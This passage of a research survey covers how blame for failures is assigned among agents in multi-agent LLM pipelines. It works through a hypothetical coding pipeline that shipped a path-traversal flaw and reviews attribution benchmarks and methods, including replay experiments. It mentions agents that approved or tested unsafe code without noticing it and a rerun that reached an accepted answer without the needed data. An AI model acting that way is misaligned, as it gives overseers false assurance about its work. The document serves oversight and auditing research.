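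**Repair.** The originator and the introducing write help with repairing the portal because they lead to the design and the line of code that need changing. *DCFA* (2026), a method for tracing agent failures, treats the decisive error as the most actionable point for repair. That makes sense for a run that someone can restart, because correcting that step makes the run succeed. It helps less once the vulnerable code is live and someone has to change the code itself.

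A degree of responsibility of 1 means that correcting one agent's work would have prevented the flaw, while 1/2 means that one other correction would also have been needed. Like the other rules, the degree describes only a single run. The next feature may have no old function to copy, in which case a safe design would be enough by itself. It would therefore be a mistake to leave the planner's instructions alone just because its degree was 1/2.

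If the vendors have agreed to share the cost of the break-in, Shapley values at least add up to the full bill, but the split depends on who counts as a separate participant. If one vendor supplied both the planner and the coder and the company treats them as one agent, the formula becomes "that agent and R and T", and each of the three gets 1/3. The vendor's share doubles from 1/6 to 1/3 although nothing in the run has changed, so vendors would have a reason to dispute what counts as one agent.

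### Blaming a checker requires a duty

A serious objection to all the calculations that count missed checks is that the more checks a company adds, the more agents it can blame when they all fail. The reviewer and tester did not write the flaw, but they get five sixths of the Shapley total. If the company had added a second reviewer that also missed the flaw, the three checkers would together get nine tenths, and each would have degree of responsibility 1.

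People outside the pipeline could also have stopped the release, such as a security consultant the company never hired or any engineer who happened to open the file. If every failure to prevent a harm counts as a cause, they are causes too, and nearly every harm has a vast number of causes.

The usual reply is that an omission deserves blame only if someone had a duty to act, so the calculation needs a norm that states what each role was required to do. Alechina and colleagues start from a plan that assigns each task to an agent, assume that the agents have accepted their tasks, and define responsibility relative to that plan. The labels in TraceElephant likewise mark a verifier as at fault only for mistakes it was supposed to catch.

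Halpern offers a way to put this into the model. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire, but people normally treat it as a background condition rather than the cause. A modeller can treat a reviewer that had no duty to check security the same way.

The portal's reviewer was told only to check that the feature worked. Suppose the same was true of the tester. Both then did their jobs, and their lack of security checks becomes part of the background. Now let H mean that the person who set up the pipeline failed to ask for a security check, and assume that one of the two agents would have caught the flaw if asked. The formula becomes

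```
(P or C) and H
```

Of the six possible orders, H completes the failure in four, and the planner's and coder's mistakes complete it in one each, so the person who set up the checks gets a 2/3 share and the planner and coder get 1/6 each. This seems closer to what most people would think about an agent that followed a bad instruction, although the calculation doesn't establish legal liability.

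The norm also determines what it means to correct an agent. In the original formula, a corrected coder ignores the invoice function but still builds the design it receives. The company might reasonably expect a coder to write safe code whatever the design. Correcting the coder would then be enough to prevent the flaw, and the formula would be "C and R and T". The planner's share would fall to zero, the other three would get 1/3 each, and the decisive error would be the coder's instead of the reviewer's.

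Some methods for tracing failures already include rules about agents' duties. *VerifyMAS* (2026) excludes agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed. That might excuse a coder that only built the planner's design, but not the portal's coder, which also copied an unsafe function. *BLADE* (2026) proposes checking what information an agent received, how the agent used it, and whether its decisions met the task's requirements, because a connection between two steps doesn't establish responsibility.

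People often disagree about what an agent should have done. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. The experts' choices differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one illustration, an analyst who expects an agent to begin with a web search blames it for starting with code, while another analyst considers that reasonable and blames a different step.

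In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several valid explanations. That is plausible, but they deliberately gave their experts no guiding perspective, so some of the disagreement may come from the lack of a shared definition. Even with a common guideline, though, each of Zhang and colleagues' experts was still unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before discussing them with the others.

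### What the agent could have known

An agent may have had a duty and still have had no way of knowing that its action would do harm. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by separating responsibility from blame. The degree of blame is the responsibility an agent could have expected to have, given what it knew before acting:

```
degree of blame = sum, over the situations the agent considers possible, of
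                  (probability of the situation)
                  × (degree of responsibility in that situation)
```

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

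Suppose the portal's reviewer estimated a 20% chance that the code contained an exploitable flaw, and a 50% chance that the tester would miss such a flaw. Its approval would have degree of responsibility 1 if the code contained a flaw and the tester missed it, and 0 otherwise. The reviewer's degree of blame is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The coder's vendor would probably object that the reviewer should have recognised such a common flaw. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar argument about a doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor actually believed, but high given what they would have learned from the medical literature. If the reviewer should have been certain of the flaw, its blame rises to 0.5. If it should also have known that the tester never tries attacks, its blame rises to 1.

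Blame can also exceed responsibility. Setting aside the two checks, suppose the planner thought there was a 40% chance that the coder would copy the old function. The planner's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the coder copies it and 1 if not, so its degree of blame is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. The coder did copy it, which lowers the planner's responsibility to 1/2, but the planner could not have counted on that when it wrote an unsafe design.

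It is hard to say what probability a language model assigned to a flaw, or whether it had any belief about it. An investigator can more easily find out what the agent had access to and whether the same model recognises the flaw when asked. The portal's reviewer may have been unable to open the old invoice function, but the unsafe join was in the file it reviewed. Sun and colleagues found that coding agents can often recognise flaws in their own code when told to look for bugs, so "it could not have known" may be a weak defence for a coder.

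Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken. They regard both as necessary for moral judgement, so a high degree of blame doesn't by itself show that anyone acted wrongly.

### Shapley credit for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply Shapley values to teams of language models, mainly to find out which agents contribute most. Yang and colleagues want to use them for training. In their example, a planner, a database agent and an analyst answer a question together and receive a score between 0 and 1. To measure each agent's contribution, the method replays the run with some agents replaced by fixed substitutes, which may do nothing. An agent that made the result worse can get a negative share.

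The proposal divides the total score only for successful runs. A failed run scores 0, which leaves nothing to divide, so the method is to find the first error instead. Not everything after that error is treated as bad, because later agents may have tried to repair it. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

Silent failures would be a problem for this kind of training. The portal's feature worked and passed its tests, so an evaluator that checked only function and tests would give the run a high score. The method would then divide that reward among the agents, possibly including the planner that specified the unsafe join.

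Shah divides the blame for failures among individual steps. In a simulated run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, testing each step separately counts the same failure twice. The two steps' Shapley values, estimated from repeated runs, were 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the exact total of 0.91.

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders and 1,024 possible subsets. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that works from one recorded run instead of rerunning the agents. A language model traces each valuable part of the final output back through that run to find which agents supplied the information behind it. The method then divides the credit among those agents by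 Shapley's rules. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than the full calculation and ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.814, where 1 is perfect).

That approach works poorly for flaws of omission, because a missing safeguard leaves no text to trace. Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent can contribute little to the output and still do serious damage when it fails. A reviewer that normally writes only "approved" is an example.

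## Finding the responsible agent by reading the log

After the company has chosen a definition of cause, someone has to find the step that fits it. A person can read the portal's short log in a few minutes, but logs from other agent teams can exceed a hundred steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search. They usually have a language model read the log and name the agent and step at fault. On the most widely used benchmark, one of the best recent methods names the right agent in about 72% of failures and the right step in about 53%. Those failures were all visible, such as wrong answers, so the figures are little evidence of how well the method would trace vulnerabilities that pass every test.

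### Three ways to question a judge

That benchmark, Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025), contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, and most of those logs are short. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and half of those have more than 32 steps. The tasks are general assistant work, such as looking up facts on the web, not software projects. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

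Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction alone would have saved the run. They tried three procedures:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers the mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

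For a log of 130 steps, the first procedure needs one question, the second up to 130, and the third about eight. The choice of procedure can also affect which kind of cause the judge finds. In the portal case, a step-by-step judge that recognised the unsafe join would stop at the design of the planner, who was the originator, before reaching the reviewer's decisive error.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent, with the all-at-once procedure, and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step, with the step-by-step procedure. Both figures appear to be averages over the two kinds of log and over tests with and without the task's correct answer. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists the separate results for GPT-4o. On the logs from algorithm-built teams, the step-by-step judge found 15.3% of the faulty steps when it wasn't given the correct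 answer and 25.5% when it was. Picking a step at random would have found 19.1%.

The judges were better at showing which agents fail most often across many runs than at identifying the responsible agent in a single case. That may be enough for a company deciding which agent to improve first, but a dispute between the planner's vendor and the reviewer's vendor is about a single case.

Newer models do much better with equally simple instructions. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the algorithm-built teams' logs and 25% to 39% of the Magentic-One logs. There were only 63 logs in the first set and 28 in the second. One Magentic-One log changes a model's score by 3.6 points, so the ranking is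 weak evidence of which model is better.

### Following an error through the log

A judge that looks for suspicious steps often picks one that merely inherited an earlier mistake. If one agent misreads a number and another uses it in a calculation, the calculation is wrong but the second agent may have done nothing wrong. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, try to avoid this by working out how information moved between steps before blaming any of them. Their method, DeFA, has four stages:

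1. **Dependency graph.** A language model works out the log's conventions, such as how a request to a tool pairs with its result, and a program links the matching steps. The model then links each step to any earlier step whose content it used. DeFA divides a long log into segments and analyses each one in full, next to summaries of the others.
2. **Candidate events.** The model checks every step against the task's requirements and lists those that may have contributed to the failure, with a reason for each.
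3. **Propagation graph.** The model traces each candidate back to its sources, and forward to the steps that repeated, worsened or corrected the error. This can add steps that the second stage missed.
4. **Verdict.** A judge compares the remaining steps. For each plausible one, it considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether doing so would have turned the failure into a success.

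In one DeFA example, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The propagation graph links these three steps. The retrieved table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the second agent left it out of the comparison. DeFA therefore attributed the error to step 16, as the human experts had.

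Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with the three simple procedures and four other methods. These are some of the results, in per cent, with the language model GLM-5.2 doing all the work. The last two columns are for Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with deliberately planted errors:

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
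| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

The propagation links between steps seem to be what helps. When Deng and colleagues hid them from the final judge but gave it all the same steps, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

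DeFA's lead looks smaller if near misses count. The all-at-once judge found the exact step in only 17.9% of the logs, but it was off by one step in another 29%. Neighbouring steps are often an instruction and the action that carries it out, and careful people might disagree about which to blame. If any answer within three steps counts as correct, the all-at-once judge scores almost as well as DeFA, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scores slightly higher (72.8% to 69.0%). This is a lenient test, because three steps either way can cover most of a short log. But an investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may gain less from DeFA than the exact-step column suggests.

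Log length is a bigger problem. On Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time, which was still better than the other methods tested.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the step at which the failure became visible, such as the wrong final answer. It traces back through every step that supplied information to that one, then moves forward and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep retrying something without making progress. Each search contributes up to two candidates, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

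With GPT-4o, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of the logs from algorithm-built teams and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. Removing its search for spreading errors lowered accuracy to 13.5% on the first kind of log and 1.7% on the second. Removing its search for loops lowered it less, to 33.3% and 31.0%. DeFA and EMFA, which came out in the same month, used different models, so their scores don't show which is better.

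Both methods use a model to judge whether a correction would have made the run succeed, but neither tests that judgment by making the correction and running the system again.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

With the same model and instructions, the simple judges found the exact step in 18% to 32% of the Who&When logs but 64% to 70% of those from Who&When Pro. The main difference may be how the failures arose. For *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a program exactly replayed the beginning of a successful run, planted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), another study of failure attribution, the benchmark keeps only the cases in which the planted error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on 300 of the text-only runs.

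Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Everything before the planted error came from a run that succeeded, so there are few other mistakes to confuse the judge, whereas a natural failure may contain half a dozen doubtful decisions. A planted error may also stand out from the steps around it because the agent did not arrive at it by its own reasoning. And because the benchmark leaves out errors that later agents repaired, every remaining one had serious consequences.

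The runs in Pro also seem shorter. Deng and colleagues' middle range of lengths is 6 to 8 steps for Pro and 11 to 32 for Who&When. Finally, the labels in Pro are more certain, so a judge loses fewer points for disagreeing with a doubtful label. The benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, so the scores don't show how much each difference matters.

The portal's flaw is much more like a natural error. The coder copied a pattern that the company already used and that the design specified, so the unsafe line would not look out of place. The results on Who&When are therefore probably a better guide here than the 80.3% on Pro, though even Who&When contains only failures that somebody noticed.

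Planted errors are still useful for training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Who&When, collected more than 2,000 automatically labeled failures for *AgenTracer*. Some came from planting errors in successful runs, and others from correcting failed runs one step at a time until a correction worked. The group used these failures to train a small model, rewarding it for naming the right agent and step. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the model found the right step in 37.3% of the algorithm-built teams' logs on Who&When and 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs. Much larger models of the time scored well below that with simple instructions, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 now beat it without special training.

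### A method made for coding pipelines

Programming adds a difficulty that most of these benchmarks don't test. The same problem often has several correct solutions, so a judge with one model answer in mind may blame an agent just for choosing a different one. *Failure Localization in Multi-Agent Code Generation via Knowledge-Guided and Transferable Reasoning* (Geng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLKR, a method designed to deal with this, and COFL, a benchmark built from MetaGPT's failed attempts at problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

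FLKR gives each role, such as architect or engineer, a responsibility score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, so they are shares of the failure. The calculation has four stages:

1. A language model trained on code turns each agent's contribution into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar contributions get similar numbers.
2. The system looks up five known strategies for the problem, each with a code outline and a line of reasoning. It compares the agent's contribution with all five and expresses the matches as shares that add up to 1.
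3. It calculates two warning signs. The first is 1 minus the largest of those shares. The second is how far the contribution lies from the average of the neighbouring agents' contributions.
4. A small neural network combines the warning signs with the contribution itself and produces the responsibility scores.

Suppose the engineer's code matches the five strategies with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The engineer's first warning sign is 0.4. If the architect's design matches all five equally, each share is 0.2 and the warning sign is 0.8, so the architect looks more suspicious. An engineer who uses a standard but less common strategy can still get a low score, because the code only has to match one of the five.

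The first warning sign can mislead, though, because the shares depend on how the strategies compare with each other, not on how good the best match is. A contribution that fits two strategies perfectly can score no higher than 0.5, while one that fits them all poorly can score higher if it fits one slightly better than the rest.

Geng and colleagues trained FLKR on 2,520 failures without human labels. Part of the training pushes the responsibility scores towards each agent's share of the total warning signs. A high score therefore mainly means that an agent's work looked unusual. The method doesn't test whether the run would have succeeded if that agent had done better.

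The method still worked well on failures that experts had labelled. These are the percentages of cases in which the role with the highest score was the one the experts held most responsible:

| Test cases | FLKR | Best simple judge |
|---|---|---|
| General COFL cases | 78% | 35% |
| 84 cases with unusual but valid strategies | 62% | 25% |
| 70 broader software tasks, such as small games and dashboards | 76% | 30% |

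COFL has 142 labelled cases. Binary search was the best of the simple judges in every row. Without the known strategies, FLKR's score fell from 78% to 58%, so the strategies accounted for much of its advantage. Its score also dropped to 62% on unusual solutions, which suggests that it still sometimes treats original work as error, although less often than the simple judges do.

Geng and colleagues also report how closely all the scores matched the experts' shares, on a scale where 1 is perfect. FLKR got 0.89 and binary search 0.78, but even a poor method can score fairly high on this measure. If the experts gave one of four roles 70% of the blame and the others 10% each, a method that blamed all four equally would get 0.69. How often FLKR identifies the right role is more informative.

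For the portal, someone would have to replace the competition strategies with a library of secure designs. Even then, the flaw might not stand out, because the portal's code differs from the usual safe way to serve a file by only one missing check. The second warning sign wouldn't help much either, because the planner's design and the coder's program matched.

FLKR identifies a role but not a step. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for identifying both the agent and the step on 127 failed programming runs from the AgenTracer data. Its trained model, also called ASCon, represents each run as two networks, one of steps and one of agents. The model analyses the steps before and after a given step separately, because the earlier ones help to show whether that step was wrong and the later ones show what it led to. It then combines each agent's steps into a profile and uses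 the profile to reassess the steps.

ASCon identified the right agent in 85.0% of the programming runs and the right step in 52.8%. The model from AgenTracer identified the right agent almost as often, in 83.5% of runs, but the right step in only 7.1%. This is probably because the same role is at fault in most of these runs, so a method can often name it without finding the mistake. High agent accuracy on code may therefore be weak evidence that a method can identify what went wrong. A vendor blamed on that evidence could reasonably ask which step was at fault.

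Huo and colleagues mention RootSE, another benchmark for coding agents, and note that redundant program structure and verbose code make coding agents' logs noisy. A log may contain whole files, most of which have nothing to do with the failure.

### Comparing repeated runs

Spectrum analysis is an old debugging technique that doesn't require understanding the code. A programmer runs many tests and records which parts of the program each test used. Parts that appear often in failed tests but rarely in successful ones are suspicious. Ge and colleagues' system, FAMAS, applies the same idea to agents' actions instead of parts of a program.

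FAMAS runs the failed task another 20 times. A language model reduces each log to a list of entries that record the agent, its action and the result, and merges entries that mean the same thing in different words. FAMAS then gives each action from the original run a score based on an existing formula:

```
score = 1/2 × (failed runs with the action / all failed runs
             + failed runs with the action / all runs with the action)
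```

The first fraction is high if the action is common among failures, and the second is high if the action is rare among successes. Suppose the portal's pipeline runs 21 times, counting the original, and ships the flaw in 12 of them. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that someone has checked every result for the flaw.)

| Action | Failed runs with it (of 12) | Safe runs with it (of 9) | Score |
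|---|---|---|---|
| Planner leaves out the folder check | 12 | 9 | 0.79 |
| Coder copies the invoice function | 10 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Reviewer approves without mentioning file paths | 12 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Tester tries only ordinary file names | 12 | 4 | 0.88 |

The reviewer's approval ranks first, with the tester's choice of file names a close second. The planner makes the same omission in every run, safe or not, so comparing runs can't show how much it matters. If all 21 runs had shipped the flaw, this formula would give the same score of 1 to every action that appeared in all of them. Spectrum analysis is therefore weakest for a pipeline that makes the same mistake every time.

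FAMAS adjusts the basic score in several ways, mostly to be fair to agents that act rarely. The adjustment with the most effect raises the scores of repeated actions. At the default setting, it multiplies an action's score by about 7.6 if the action occurs twice in the failed run, and by 1 if it occurs once. This suits failures in which an agent keeps retrying a bad web search. In a coding pipeline, it could shift suspicion from a planner that made one bad decision to a coder that made many similar edits.

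On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of cases and the right action in 29.4%, compared with 21.2% for the right action using the basic formula alone. These were good results in 2025, but DeFA now does better from a single log. FAMAS is also slow, taking about 105 minutes per failure on average and up to 248 minutes for complex runs. Its advantage is that it relies on what happened in other runs, while the other methods depend on a judge's reading of a single run.

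### What a judging model represents internally

A model that names the wrong step may still have computed information that helps identify the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of each step in a log to tell the failing step from the others. On a new log, they predicted that the step with the highest score was the failing one.

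The probes did much better than the models' own answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, named the right step in at most 14.3% of the logs from algorithm-built teams with any of the simple procedures. A probe reading the same model's activations found it in 47.6%. On the Magentic-One logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name may be an overstatement. The probes were trained on labelled failures, while the models got only instructions, so a probe could have learned general patterns, such as how early in a run the labelled mistakes tend to occur. The smallest model's results also suggest this, because a model with a fourteenth of the 7B model's parameters probably understands little about why these runs failed. Its probe still found the right step in 36.5% of the first kind of log, and in only one fewer log of the second kind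 than the 7B model's probe. The strongest 2026 models also beat the best probe by answering the question directly, though nobody outside the companies that own them can probe their activations.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to make the models use this information. They looked for attention heads (parts of the model that select which earlier text to draw on) that tended to focus on the failing step. They then passed those heads' selections to the heads that most influenced the answer. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on the first kind of log and 10.7% on the second, so at least part of what the probes detected can improve the model's answer.

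Later steps in a log can mislead a search for the original error. After one wrong click, an agent may spend many steps on the wrong page, and its failed attempts to recover look worse than the click. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called SOAP, which scores each step by how unusual a model's activations are compared with those for steps from other failed runs. SOAP then uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps each later step drew on, and passes part of the later step's score back to them.

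With Qwen3.5-9B reading the logs, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the test logs from algorithm-built teams and 34.5% of the Magentic-One logs. The next best method with the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. The model that reads the log doesn't have to be the one that ran the agents, so the company could use SOAP on the portal's log even if its vendors kept their own models closed.

### How reliable the human labels are

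The accuracy figures here measure agreement with human labels, except those on Who&When Pro and the AgenTracer data, which are labeled automatically. People often disagree about these cases. Chen and colleagues report that TraceElephant's annotators at first agreed only moderately on which step was responsible and somewhat more on which agent was (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone accepted one answer, so the final labels look more certain than the first opinions were.

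In and colleagues argue that models are good at failure attribution and that benchmarks understate their ability. On their own benchmark, which accepts several valid explanations for one failure, models that answered several times found many of the different steps that human experts had marked. The researchers suggest ranking steps by how many experts blame them, so that a team starts with the mistakes experts most agree on.

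In Deng and colleagues' results, many of the judges' answers that were marked wrong were one step away from the label, which fits this argument. But a model that answers several times also has more chances to match some expert's opinion. And disputed labels don't explain why accuracy falls so sharply on long logs, unless experts also disagree far more about those. The models probably do miss mistakes, and the benchmarks probably also count some reasonable answers as wrong.

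It may also be that no agent is responsible. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and set 12 aside because nothing an agent did had caused the failure. A method that always names an agent would have wrongly blamed one in each of those 12 runs.

For the coding results, Geng and colleagues had experts divide responsibility between roles, which allows for shared blame. They don't report how closely the experts agreed, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining 22% is FLKR's error.

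### No failure signal to start from

The main limit of these methods for security is that they all start from a run that somebody already knows has failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues state this assumption, which is reasonable for their purpose because a program can often check whether an answer is right. But a vulnerability gives no such signal. The portal's log records a working feature, an approval and a series of passed tests, and it would have looked the same before the break-in.

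Without the signal, the methods have little information to use. EMFA derives its definition of success from the user's request alone, and the portal lets customers download their monthly reports, as requested. DeFA looks for steps that may have violated the task's requirements, but nobody had written down a requirement about file paths. FAMAS would count all 21 runs as successes, leaving no failures to compare them with.

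These methods pick the most suspicious step in a log even when nothing is wrong, so a company can't find flaws by running them on every log. In Bai and colleagues' second study, 2.6% of runs contained a confirmed silent failure. At that rate, 26 of 1,000 logs would contain such a failure, and a method that always names a step would also name one in the other 974. The company would first need a separate way to detect the flaw, such as a security scanner or a person who tries to break in.

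These methods become more useful once someone has found the flaw. The company could then give the judge a description of exactly what went wrong and which line caused it, which is more information than the judges had in most of these experiments. It could also turn the attack into a test that fails whenever the portal returns `etc/passwd`, and FAMAS could use that test to sort its repeated runs.

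The methods' accuracy in that case is unknown, because the benchmarks described here contain only visible failures. Knowing the vulnerable line should make the search easier, but many silent failures are omissions, so there is nothing to trace through a dependency graph.

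## Finding the responsible agent by rerunning the pipeline

A language model that reads the portal's log may name the reviewer's approval as the decisive error. This implies that the flaw would not have shipped if the reviewer had acted differently and the other agents had responded to that change. If the company can still run its pipeline, it can test this claim by restoring the pipeline to the moment before the review, changing the reviewer's instructions, letting the agents continue, and checking whether the flaw still ships.

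A single replay of this kind proves little, because agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful web-task runs by teams of agents, three times each with the same settings. In 39 cases, at least one rerun failed. Reruns can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one task, agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but they never found the weather data. In a rerun, the agents still gave the accepted answer, 30%, without the data, while acknowledging that they relied on general patterns.

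The experiment therefore needs a control, in which the investigator restores the same step, changes nothing and lets the agents continue. Canale and Soulis (2026) call this a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They chose 62 failed runs that seldom recovered when restarted early (3.5% of the time on average). But the same runs succeeded 27.7% of the time when restarted at random steps with the agent's action unchanged. Without a placebo at the same step, an investigator might credit those successes to a useless change.

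### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a causal model with this structure:

```
s0, (a1, o1), (a2, o2), ..., (an, on), y
```

The agent starts from the state *s*0. At each step *k* it has a state *s*k, which contains its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. From this state the model chooses an action *a*k, partly at random, and a tool returns the result *o*k. At the end, a function supplied by the investigator gives the run a score *y* between 0 and 1. The investigator can intervene in five ways:

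| Intervention | What changes | Example from the portal |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model decides again | The reviewer reads the same code a second time |
| Action | The investigator dictates the action | The reviewer rejects the code |
| Observation | The investigator replaces a tool's result | The coder opens a safe version of the invoice function |
| Context | The investigator edits what the agent has read | The reviewer's instructions include a security check |
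| Policy | A different model takes over from this step | Another model does the review and everything after it |

After each intervention, the method runs the rest of the pipeline many times. It reports the share of bad outcomes and the difference from the original run, each with a confidence interval. The method bases attribution on resampling because resampling shows how much the outcome depended on one decision, without requiring anyone to know the right decision.

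Redrawing an early step exaggerates its effect, because the later agents also decide again. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, each goes wrong 30% of the time, and both went wrong in the recorded run. If the investigator redraws only the second step, the run still fails 30% of the time, a drop of 70 percentage points. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the run fails 9% of the time, a drop of 91 points. An investigator could in principle cancel the later variation by giving every branch the same random numbers, but Shah considers this hard once the branches contain different text.

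The two drops overlap, so Shah divides the blame between the steps by estimating Shapley values from samples. The method goes through the steps in random orders, pairing each order with its reverse. In each order, it fixes the steps at their recorded actions one at a time, redraws those not yet fixed, and measures how the failure rate changes. In the example, fixing one step raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if the other step is redrawn, and from 30% to 100% if the other is already fixed. Each step's share of the blame is the average of these two increases, 21 and 70 points, which is 45.5 points.

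That is close to the 0.44 and 0.45 from Shah's simulation, which also gave about zero for a third step that didn't matter. In another simulation, which had a single decisive step, the method found it. The method has been validated only on these synthetic cases, so no one has yet measured how often it finds the right step in a real agent's failure.

### Replaying the portal's run

For the portal, the outcome measure has to be a security test, because the pipeline's own tests would count every run as a success. The company can copy the server into an isolated environment, put a harmless marker file just outside the reports folder, and request `../marker.txt`. The client sending the request must leave the `..` in place. A run scores 1 if the released program returns the marker file. The company should also check that `march.pdf` still downloads, since a change that broke all downloads would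 otherwise look like a fix.

Suppose the company continues the run 40 times under each of six conditions. (The results are invented, because nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on a coding pipeline.)

| Restored just before | Change | Flaw ships, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 24 |
| Coding | Safe design | 23 |
| Coding | Safe version of the invoice function | 24 |
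| Coding | Both | 1 |
| Review | None | 24 |
| Review | Instruction to check security | 12 |

A company that tried only one change at a time would wrongly clear both the design and the invoice function, because their effect appears only in the fourth row. The new instruction for the reviewer halves the rate by itself.

The number of reruns matters as much as the choice of changes. To tell a 30% rate of flawed output from a 60% rate, a standard formula gives the number of reruns needed for each version:

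```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
  = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09
  ≈ 39
```

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The company therefore needs about 40 reruns of each version, or 80 in total. With only 10 of each, results of 6 and 3 flawed programs would give a 95% interval for the difference of −12 to 72 percentage points, which includes zero. With 40 of each and the same flaw rates, the interval is about 9 to 51 points. Smaller differences take far more reruns to detect, about 350 of each version for 30% versus 40%.

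The company also can't rule out the planner. The results for the original and safe designs differ by only one run in 40, but the interval for that difference runs from about −19 to 24 percentage points, so the safe design could still have a moderate effect.

### Testing a suspicion by editing a step

Resampling every step is wasteful if the investigator already suspects one of them. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a suspicion and test it. They also reviewed 29 cases from the Who&When benchmark and found the labelled step doubtful in 14, often because the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.

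Their system, DoVer, therefore splits a failed run into attempts, each beginning when the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, a language model reads the log and names a suspect step. It then writes an edit to either the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. DoVer restores the state just before that step, applies the edit, and runs the agents forward three times.

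The edits turned 17.6% of the attempts into successes on the harder sets of general assistant tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49% on school mathematics problems, which used a different team of agents. All these runs used GPT-4o, so current agents may carry out the edits better.

DoVer counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit but still make almost no progress. In one refuted case, the model blamed an agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. On the harder tasks, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents could not do what the edit required. For example, one web-browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so.

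Ma and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original failure, so their success rates include some runs that succeeded by chance. In the portal's invented results, 40% of the unedited continuations were safe. At that rate, an edit that did nothing would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three rule 35% of the time.

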